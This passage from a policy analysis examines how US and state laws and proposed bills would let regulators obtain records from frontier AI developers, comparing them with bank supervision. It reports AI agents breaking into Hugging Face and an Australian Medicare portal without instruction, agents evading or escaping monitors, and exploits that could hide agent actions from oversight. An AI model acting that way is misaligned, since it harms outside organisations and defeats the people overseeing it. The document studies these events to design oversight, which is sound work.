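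The October statement mentions only one agreement, a memorandum of understanding with the developers. This appears to be the White House accord of late September, whose principles are voluntary and which Trump called "morally binding". A White House task force can't make such a promise a legal duty by announcing that it is one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. The government would face the same objection if it tried to punish a developer for ignoring the statement.

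Officials have been inconsistent about whether a duty exists. On October 17, eight days after the statement, the Force's head, Jay Clayton, was still explaining why it was *considering* mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force has until about February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation on October 4, to make recommendations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process, said on November 4 that the Force would publish the laws that apply to AI developers within "the next week or two" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*).

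Other pressures may still lead developers to follow the instruction. They want federal contracts, and the FTC, whose chair helps to lead the Force, sent Anthropic and OpenAI its own legally backed demands five days after the statement. The FTC might also be able to bring a deception case against a company that publicly promises to report incidents and then hides them. Making a false report to a federal agency can be a crime, but failing to report generally isn't unless a law requires it. Infobae, citing Ars Technica, says Anthropic and OpenAI had in some cases been slow to notify those affected.

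The best federal definition of an incident so far is in voluntary guidance that three agencies issued on October 16. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes the guidance's ten practices. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI.) It also covers near misses. The visa applications would probably count, since nobody told the model to use the real website and the guidance gives unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example. But a developer could avoid the label by arguing that its agent was following instructions, which is how FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has described rogue agents' behaviour.

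Later federal steps have relied more on encouragement. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's website, reports that the Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If the report is right, leniency will attract developers only as far as they fear an agency could otherwise find out and act. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies also told the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and that a committee would meet by January 31 to review compliance with the accord. These commitments give federal officials no right to the auditors' evidence.

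The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the group will coordinate civil and criminal enforcement and deal with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf. The department's prosecutors can already use grand juries to obtain records in criminal cases, but failing to report under the October statement would not by itself be a crime.

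### What state officials receive

Under California's SB 53, most filings go to the Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act exempts these reports from public records requests.

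The SB 53 summaries give an official the developer's conclusions but not the test results behind them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the law provides no independent way to verify the summaries. The law does protect certain employees who report dangers, so an official may learn from one of them that a summary left something out.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused no such harm, as far as is publicly known. OpenAI might still have had to report it, because the definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. But the deception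 must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could dispute that either condition was met.

The Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, can obtain underlying records through California's Government Code without relying on the Act itself. The Code lets heads of state departments issue subpoenas and written questions when they investigate possible violations of laws they oversee. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court upheld such demands before a lawsuit is filed, on much the same reasoning as *Morton Salt*. The Office of Emergency Services, which reads the filings first, would probably have to refer suspected violations to the Attorney General.

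New York's amended RAISE Act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and report incidents to it within 72 hours. Officials will also receive summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models. The department's bank examiners can read a state bank's files every year, but the Act does not appear to give the AI office an equivalent right over developers. The department's head has a general power to subpoena records in investigations, but whether it covers the AI office's work is untested. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties and use her existing subpoena powers over business fraud and illegality.

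Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. The attorney general can already use the state's Consumer Fraud Act to subpoena a company and require sworn answers, but the request must concern a possible unfair or deceptive practice.

Two California bills from 2025 concerned the third parties that check AI developers. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models and receive annual reports from those organisations. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Under either bill, officials would have learned more about the certifiers or auditors than about the records they had reviewed. Officials would still have needed a subpoena under another law to get the developer's own records.

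### What the FRONTIER Act would give officials

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. The House referred it to committee, and there has been no public sign of a vote. It seems to be the audit bill that Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) attributed to a bipartisan group of six House members. Lawmakers also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt models.

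The bill, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would impose more duties on bigger developers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents. A developer would also have to register and hire an annual auditor if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. If those figures exceeded $5 billion and $10 billion, it would also need an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

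| Recipient | What the recipient would get |
|---|---|
| Annual auditor | Materials, records, staff and systems needed to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework |
| Licensed verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems needed to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, including for internal use |
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Incident reports; summaries of internal risks, normally every three months; verifiers' reports at least every six months; their supporting materials on request |
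| U.S. Attorney General | Redacted audit reports; verifiers' unredacted reports and supporting materials on request |
| State attorneys general who opt in | Incident reports, internal-risk summaries and verifiers' reports |

The verifier would have much stronger rights than Wijk and colleagues had in their inquiry into the July break-in. It would send its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't redact it first. It would also have to describe any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

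The under secretary's rights to the annual audit reports are less clear. One clause gives her only a redacted copy on request, though the developer must already have published one. But another requires that she receive the full text of any document a developer redacts before publishing. So she could probably read the whole audit report, while the Attorney General could not.

The bill does not give Commerce subpoena power or a right to enter a developer's premises and question its staff. To see material that the verifier hadn't used in its report, the under secretary would have to order an extra assessment. She could do so to check earlier findings or corrections, or to monitor significant changes in risk, including after an incident. The verifier would then ask the developer for the records, and the under secretary could request the materials supporting the new report.

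This route could produce a lot of evidence, but the verifier would choose what to pursue. If the regulator suspected that executives had ignored a warning, she could order a new assessment after the incident, but the bill doesn't say that she can name the people to interview or the messages to collect. "Supporting materials" may also leave out a message that the verifier read and considered unimportant. The two steps take time, during which a developer could lawfully delete any records it had no duty to preserve.

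Another weakness is that the bill's list of verification breaches that carry fines omits refusing to give officials the unredacted report and supporting materials, and failing to keep assessment records. This may be a drafting mistake, because the list includes a subsection that only lets state attorneys general opt in to reports, which a developer could hardly violate. Several cross-references elsewhere in the bill also use letters for definitions that now have numbers, so the drafters may have rearranged the text without updating the list.

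The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but would have no accompanying power to investigate. The Secretary could order a suspension on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, or one of up to 45 days on a preliminary determination. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary would need adequate evidence to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. A verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it, but only the very largest developers would have a verifier.

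The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 lets CISA request information from a covered company that it believes has failed to report an incident. If CISA gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the company doesn't comply, CISA can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can go to court. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce investigate incidents that a developer had not reported.

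### The July break-in under the FRONTIER Act

The bill defines reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53 does, because a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. But it does not define "loss of control". The 72 hours begin when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

In the July case, the definition would have determined whether a report could have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders took its compromised software store offline on July 5. If the agents' takeover of that store counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If only the break-in at another company counted, the report would have been due three days after OpenAI made the connection on July 20, and by then OpenAI had already published its first account.

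An early report might have achieved little. Officials would have learned the date, why the event qualified, whether it involved internal use, and anything else that regulations required. They would have needed to understand the danger faster than OpenAI's own staff did. But an official who knew about the takeover on July 8 could at least have asked why OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests the day before.

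OpenAI could also have argued that the bill did not cover the research model. Under the bill, a foundation model is one that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce, and OpenAI had not released this one. The argument looks weak because the bill expressly regulates internal use in several places. It also would not apply to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from public records requests, but not incident reports. To withhold those, Commerce would probably have to rely on the ordinary exemption for confidential business information. The bill also has no exception, like the one for banks, that would let a developer show a verifier its lawyers' incident review without waiving privilege.

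### How the bill would limit the states

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California could argue that obligations already in force are not new, but a developer would reply that the bill bars states from enforcing such laws, not only from adopting them.

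States could not easily get around the bill by creating their own inspectors, because it would block state requirements that developers provide model weights, training data, source code or test results for outside assessments of catastrophic risk. It would not affect generally applicable laws, so a state attorney general could still subpoena a developer over suspected deception, as New York's did in June 2026.

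Officials in states that opted in would receive the federal incident reports and could sue for penalties. That would be a clear improvement for a state with no frontier AI law. California and New York would gain access to verifiers' reports, but if courts read the bar broadly, the two states could no longer decide what developers must report.

### A rival bill with direct demands

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Officials could ask developers directly for code, training data and model weights, without waiting for a private verifier to decide that the material mattered.

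Kwon and Casper identify a serious gap in this bill. It can be enforced only when a developer releases a system outside the company. A developer could use a very capable model internally for months, and officials could not penalize it for refusing to hand over the weights. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but officials must go through a verifier to get the records.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
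|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced September 2025 |
| Covers internal use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for enforcement |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, large ones | Yes, large ones | No |
| Can officials demand underlying records? | Through the Attorney General's existing subpoenas | Through existing subpoenas | Only what supports a verifier's report | Yes: code, data and weights |

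A request for code, weights and data would not cover the company's tickets, transcripts and messages. A combined statute would need the Risk Evaluation Act's direct requests, the FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal use, and a definition of records that includes all six of these kinds of material.

### The jurisdiction problem

All these laws apply above some threshold, and the information that shows whether a company has crossed it is often held inside the company. Kwon and Casper call this circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Officials may find no trace of a model that its developer uses only internally, because it lacks the outside users who can report how a released model behaves.

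Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is the hardest threshold to check from outside. A common approximation is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. For a model that uses one trillion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. With 20 trillion tokens, the result is 1.2 × 10^26, and the laws apply.

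Leading developers now seldom publish either number, so an outsider's estimate can easily be wrong by more than the gap between those two examples. The formula also covers only the initial training, while both laws add the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate the total for the research model behind most of the July attack.

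SB 53 also makes some duties depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define the word. A developer might decide that 200 engineers using an unreleased model every day is not extensive use. If the developer is wrong, officials will not learn of the mistake from any filing.

A subpoena power largely solves this problem once officials suspect a particular company, because *Oklahoma Press* lets them collect the evidence before they prove that the law applies. An agency that can only receive filings cannot do this. Officials also need some reason to look at one company rather than another, and they may never find one if the model is unreleased.

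### How registration helps

Registration makes the company declare first that the law applies to it. Officials can compare the list of registered developers with public information about data centres, chip purchases and spending, and ask an unlisted company why it has not registered. The FRONTIER Act would also require each registered developer to name a person responsible for answering inquiries.

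The disclosure statement itself would contain little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Kwon and Casper write that New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not their internal systems. An official could confirm that OpenAI was registered and still not know that the research model existed.

A more useful statement would list every model above the compute threshold, including unreleased ones, with its training compute and the date when staff first used it. Companies that spend enough to train such a model but say they haven't could file a signed statement giving the largest amount of compute they had used. Officials could then punish a company for giving a false figure, whereas a company that doesn't register can say that it misread the threshold.

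Reports on computing clusters would help to test those figures. At full speed, a cluster that met the 2023 order's threshold would reach 10^26 operations in:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity. At 40% of capacity, the same run would take about 29 days. If a company operated several such clusters for a year and reported no model above the threshold, officials would have good reason to ask what it had been running on them.

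Cloud companies could provide another check, since they know how much computing their customers rent. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers tell the government when foreign customers train the most powerful models, as Mobile World Live reported. A similar rule covering domestic customers would give officials a source of information that the developer doesn't control. It wouldn't cover developers that train in their own data centres, and the provider might know only how many chips a customer used, not whether the customer was training a model or answering users' questions.

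Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that failed to register would face a specific fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The bill would also forbid the company to develop or operate a frontier model until it registered, which is a stronger threat, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban. She would first have to show that the company had trained a frontier model, but the bill gives her no new power to demand the training records that would prove it.

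## Whether frontier AI developers should face comparable powers

An OCC examiner can sit in a large bank's offices and read its files, but no AI law now in force in the United States lets an official do the same at OpenAI or Anthropic. Advocates of supervision want officials to have that access. Opponents doubt that officials would understand the records or could be trusted with them.

### The case for supervision

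The advocates' main text is Peter Wills's article *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. His summary, *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that a legislature forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports from developers and ask for more information when something worried them. They could read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. At first they would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

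Wills first argues that detailed rules go out of date quickly. A rule written in 2025 might have required developers to keep test agents off the internet without mentioning the internal software store where OpenAI's agents left notes for one another. A supervisor could have asked about the store as soon as anyone noticed the notes. Wills also concedes that many of the worst risks are still speculative, and sees supervision as a way to watch for them without restricting development too early. A legislature could instead write a broad rule, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions, which would go out of date more slowly, but someone would still have to find out whether the company had obeyed it.

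Developers also know far more about their systems than officials do. Charnock and colleagues recount that one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking the monitors that watch its internal agents. Changing one software setting made an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An official who had only Anthropic's published reports would not have known to ask about it.

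The third argument is that few firms need watching. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. A regulator could assign a team to each of half a dozen companies, but not to every business that uses a chatbot. Bennett's essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that continuous attention from officials who know a company well matters more than a desk in its offices.

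Internal deployment strengthens all three arguments. A model used only by staff has no outside users to report its faults, and Kwon and Casper point out that it may also have fewer safeguards and much wider permissions, including the ability to start training runs. The company can also retrain it or connect it to other systems at any time, so an assessment may soon be out of date.

These arguments support regular access to records more strongly than they support wide discretion to act on what the records show. A legislature could give officials an examiner's right to read and test, but require a published rule or a reviewable order before they delay a release.

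### The Medicare portal case

Opponents of compulsory access can argue that developers already disclose their incidents. A case in Australia tested that argument. Early on June 19, 2026, Canberra time (June 18 in American accounts), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

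Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and texts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
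| September 11 | Agency staff read the email |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI therefore told the agency 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after recording it. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Even if that is true, the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same flaw.

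Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. His answer is strong evidence that voluntary disclosure is useful, but also that regulators should not rely on it, since Australia learned of the breach only when OpenAI chose to disclose it.

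OpenAI's practice has since improved. It told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said the company had been trying to develop a standard for its "voluntary actions" and would support mandatory disclosure. The Australian government is considering requiring it.

A reporting duty alone might not be enough. Australia already requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal data to its privacy regulator, but iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a federal audit found Services Australia had taken 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 breaches. A duty that begins when a developer notices an incident would have brought the Medicare warning forward to August at the earliest. For the warning to come in June, OpenAI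 would have needed better monitoring, or someone with the right to test the monitoring it had.

Officials can also delay public disclosure. The emails show that the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

### Objections to supervision

Bank examiners can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio, but there is no agreed limit on the risk of an AI agent escaping. Without a standard, an examiner may impose her own preferences, and Wills accepts that companies may not know how to comply. But she can still check a company's factual claims. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI reported leaving less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic unmonitored. Yet its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An examiner could have discovered this without deciding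 how much monitoring is enough, but she would need a standard before ordering OpenAI to change anything.

Governments also struggle to hire people who could do this work. Wills suggests offering them public service and real authority instead of developers' salaries. That will persuade some people, but probably not enough. The pilots suggest that teams can be small. METR needed one researcher to find serious flaws at Anthropic, and two outside researchers found more at OpenAI in about three weeks. But a regulator that commissioned outside experts, as British financial regulators do with "skilled persons", would still draw on the same small pool of people as the developers and evaluation groups.

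Bennett treats capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, as a central problem. An examiner who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. American law imposes a one-year ban on certain senior bank examiners taking paid work at a bank they supervised. A similar rule would suit AI, but a ban covering every frontier developer would close much of the field to machine-learning specialists and make examiners harder to recruit. Rotating examiners between companies would hinder recruitment less, although each new examiner would have to learn the company's systems.

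Staff may write less down if they expect officials to read it. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. They also expect some employees to tell an on-site visitor about concerns they haven't raised with management. No study of AI companies shows which effect is larger. A statute could bar officials from penalising a company merely because an employee wrote down a concern, but let them penalise it for ignoring one.

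Information can also leak from regulators, as the intrusion into the OCC's email showed. Leaving model weights and working exploits with the developers would remove the worst of that risk, but examiners' notes could still reveal a lot.

Political misuse is harder to answer. Examining all developers on the same schedule and giving written reasons would expose some of it. But Wills wants supervisors to have discretion over when and how to intervene, and a hostile government could use that discretion too. An informal request to postpone a release for three weeks could do a developer great damage during a share offering and leave a court nothing to review. Requiring a written order for any delay would sacrifice some of the speed that Wills values, but this seems worthwhile after the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

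A final objection is that compliance has fixed costs, which burden small companies most. Limiting examinations to the companies that spend the most, in line with Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, answers most of this objection, but it would miss a smaller company that trains or adapts a dangerous model cheaply. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring every frontier developer to report incidents and letting the regulator examine a smaller developer after a report of a serious incident.

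### Private auditors and whistleblowers

Legislatures could leave inspections to private firms. From January 1, 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an auditing group founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, supported the bill. AVERI argues in its founding paper that an audit is credible only if the auditor has deep, secure access to non-public information.

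An auditor can bring skills that an agency lacks, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a vague framework can pass easily.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden. An OpenAI employee could have told Australia about the portal in August, though none is known to have done so. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act comparable to the one in SB 53. Someone must also be able to demand the records that would confirm a tip. Even an agency with that power can waste a good tip, as the SEC did with the complaints about Madoff.

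### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, who usually work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues studied how to organise such assessments by comparing METR's work at Anthropic and the Hugging Face inquiry with inspections in banking, nuclear power and other industries. Their paper is a policy analysis, so it can't establish how often embedding prevents incidents, but it shows that evaluators can find faults that tests through an external interface would miss. METR discovered that Anthropic's monitors ignored subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, and Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

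The paper recommends continuous assessments of how internal agents are monitored, what permissions they have and how well the models are aligned, partly because a company that chooses the timing may invite evaluators only when it expects favourable results. Serious concerns would go first to a named senior employee and then to the board. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a way to report concerns to government, but they expect this to be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary.

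METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to a further pilot at OpenAI, which ran from July 21 to August 11. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

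Both companies have since made longer commitments. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, whereas an open letter from evaluators says they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

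### The dispute over publication

Evaluators and developers disagree about how much the public should see. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

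In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as recently as October 5. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over full reports. Both companies fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. However, the details a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained a model, may also explain why the model is dangerous.

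Apollo's November terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

A law could reduce the conflict by requiring that the full report go to a regulator and a redacted version to the public. The regulator could then check whether the redactions hid a danger. That would not help much if the developer had already withheld the relevant records from the evaluator.

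### How much access an audit needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether auditors can make up for limited access to a model with more queries or more computing power. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying how large each auditor was, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model's internal activity it could see.

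In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. The measure was:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction, *A* is the person's group, and the formula gives the difference between the two groups' average predictions. More queries and larger auditors improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

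Access mattered most when the auditor had to detect a developer cheating by reporting the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. When auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models, seeing a single layer of internal activity gave most of the benefit of access. With unfamiliar kinds of lie, deeper access did not always help, though more computing power did.

A regulator that trusts a developer's answers can therefore learn a lot without access to the model's internals, but one that suspects tampering needs that access. The first two tasks used small classifiers built for the study, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. Goyal and colleagues also did not test the effect of access to logs or documents.

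### The Hugging Face incident under three regimes

The July break-in shows how much timing differs between a subpoena issued after the event, a standing examination and an auditor that reports to an agency. The comparison assumes competent officials, a cooperative company, examiners permanently assigned to OpenAI, and an auditor working under rules like those the FRONTIER Act would set for its licensed verifiers.

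| | Subpoena afterwards | Standing examination | Auditor reporting to an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the July 7 restart | Officials know nothing | Examiners could know of the gap in monitoring, the June 27 alert and the July 5 compromise | The auditor could know the same; the agency probably would not |
| During the attack, July 11–13 | Officials know nothing | Examiners know that the tests have resumed, but probably not that Hugging Face is a target | The agency may have a short incident report |
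| By the end of August | Officials may have the first tickets, messages and transcripts | Examiners have most of the internal record | The agency has an incident report and perhaps the start of an extra assessment |
| What the public learns | Little, unless the agency sues | Whatever the statute requires examiners to publish | A redacted annual audit, later |

An agency relying on subpoenas could not have known whom to ask until OpenAI identified itself on July 21. If it had sent a demand the next day and allowed 30 days, the first documents would have arrived on August 21. The FTC actually sent its demand on October 14. A subpoena could have obtained more staff messages than the outside investigators saw, but it could not have restored a message board that OpenAI had already erased. In the Medicare case, no agency would have known to send a subpoena.

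Permanent examiners would have had the best chance of acting early. A routine question in the spring about which tests the monitors skipped could have exposed the gap, without examiners having to spot the June 27 alert among thousands of others. After July 5, they could have asked what had changed before the tests resumed. Whether OpenAI would then have waited depends on whether the examiners could order it to. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found problems in time but did not get them fixed. An annual visit would have been much less useful, since one in March would have missed all of these events.

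An auditor in OpenAI's offices might have seen as much as an examiner. But the auditor's regular report could have come months later under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, and a compromised software store probably would not have counted as an imminent catastrophic risk, which requires a warning within 72 hours. The agency might have had OpenAI's own incident report by July 8 and could then have ordered an extra assessment, though the auditor would have chosen most of the evidence.

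Wijk and colleagues arrived on July 29 and published within a month, which was faster than the subpoena. Their access had a weaker legal basis, however, because it depended on an invitation from OpenAI.

### Choosing the powers

Some financial rules would suit AI developers with little change, but others depend on features that only banks and brokers have.

| Design choice | Worth borrowing from finance | Poor fit for AI |
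|---|---|---|
| Records | Fixed retention periods and audit trails | A vague duty to keep messages about "business as such" |
| Trigger | Examination without suspicion | Visits 12 to 18 months apart |
| Copies | Protection of privilege when a company shares files | Near-total secrecy for examination findings |
| Court review | Court enforcement of disputed subpoenas | Reliance on the company's need for its regulator's goodwill |
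| Penalty | Fines that the agency can impose itself | Small fixed daily amounts |
| Time to sue | Longer periods for concealed fraud | Limits that depend on harm to a bank or investor |

A retention duty should name the records it covers, including test results, agent transcripts, release decisions and board papers. OpenAI says it is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Storing that much data at $20 per terabyte a month would cost about $12 million a year, roughly the cost of 24 days of the review, so officials should search samples before demanding a review of everything.

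Investigations should take place both on a schedule and after incidents. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* suggested requiring companies to submit to an investigation once an incident reaches a set severity. But severity is hard to judge early. Services Australia first rated the Medicare breach as "low" impact, and the deputy prime minister later called it "utterly unacceptable". It would be safer to let officials first inquire briefly into any loss of control, then decide whether to go further. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

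The developer should hold the weights and the most dangerous files, and the regulator should keep copies of the tickets, messages and logs that support its findings. Bank regulators keep their findings secret partly because bad news can cause a bank run. AI developers don't face this risk because they have no depositors, so the regulator could publish its main conclusions once the developer has fixed any flaw they reveal.

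AI developers would not need their examiners' approval for mergers and branches, as banks do, so they would have more reason to fight demands for records in court. A quick hearing before a judge, with the disputed files preserved in the meantime, therefore matters more for AI developers than for banks. A judge should also be able to review an order to stop a test, but an urgent order should take effect before the review, because AI agents can do damage within days.

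Penalties have to match the companies' size. A bank whose affiliate won't cooperate faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, which is less than one hundredth of what OpenAI spends each day on its review. A penalty set as a percentage of worldwide turnover, as in the EU, would grow with the company. The penalty for a false or incomplete answer should be at least as high as the penalty for refusing to answer.

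The False Claims Act gives the government three years from discovering a violation to sue, with an outer limit of ten years after the violation. The same deadline would suit concealed violations by AI developers. The Medicare emails show why the law must name the official whose knowledge counts. Otherwise a developer could try to start the three-year period by emailing an inbox that nobody in authority reads.
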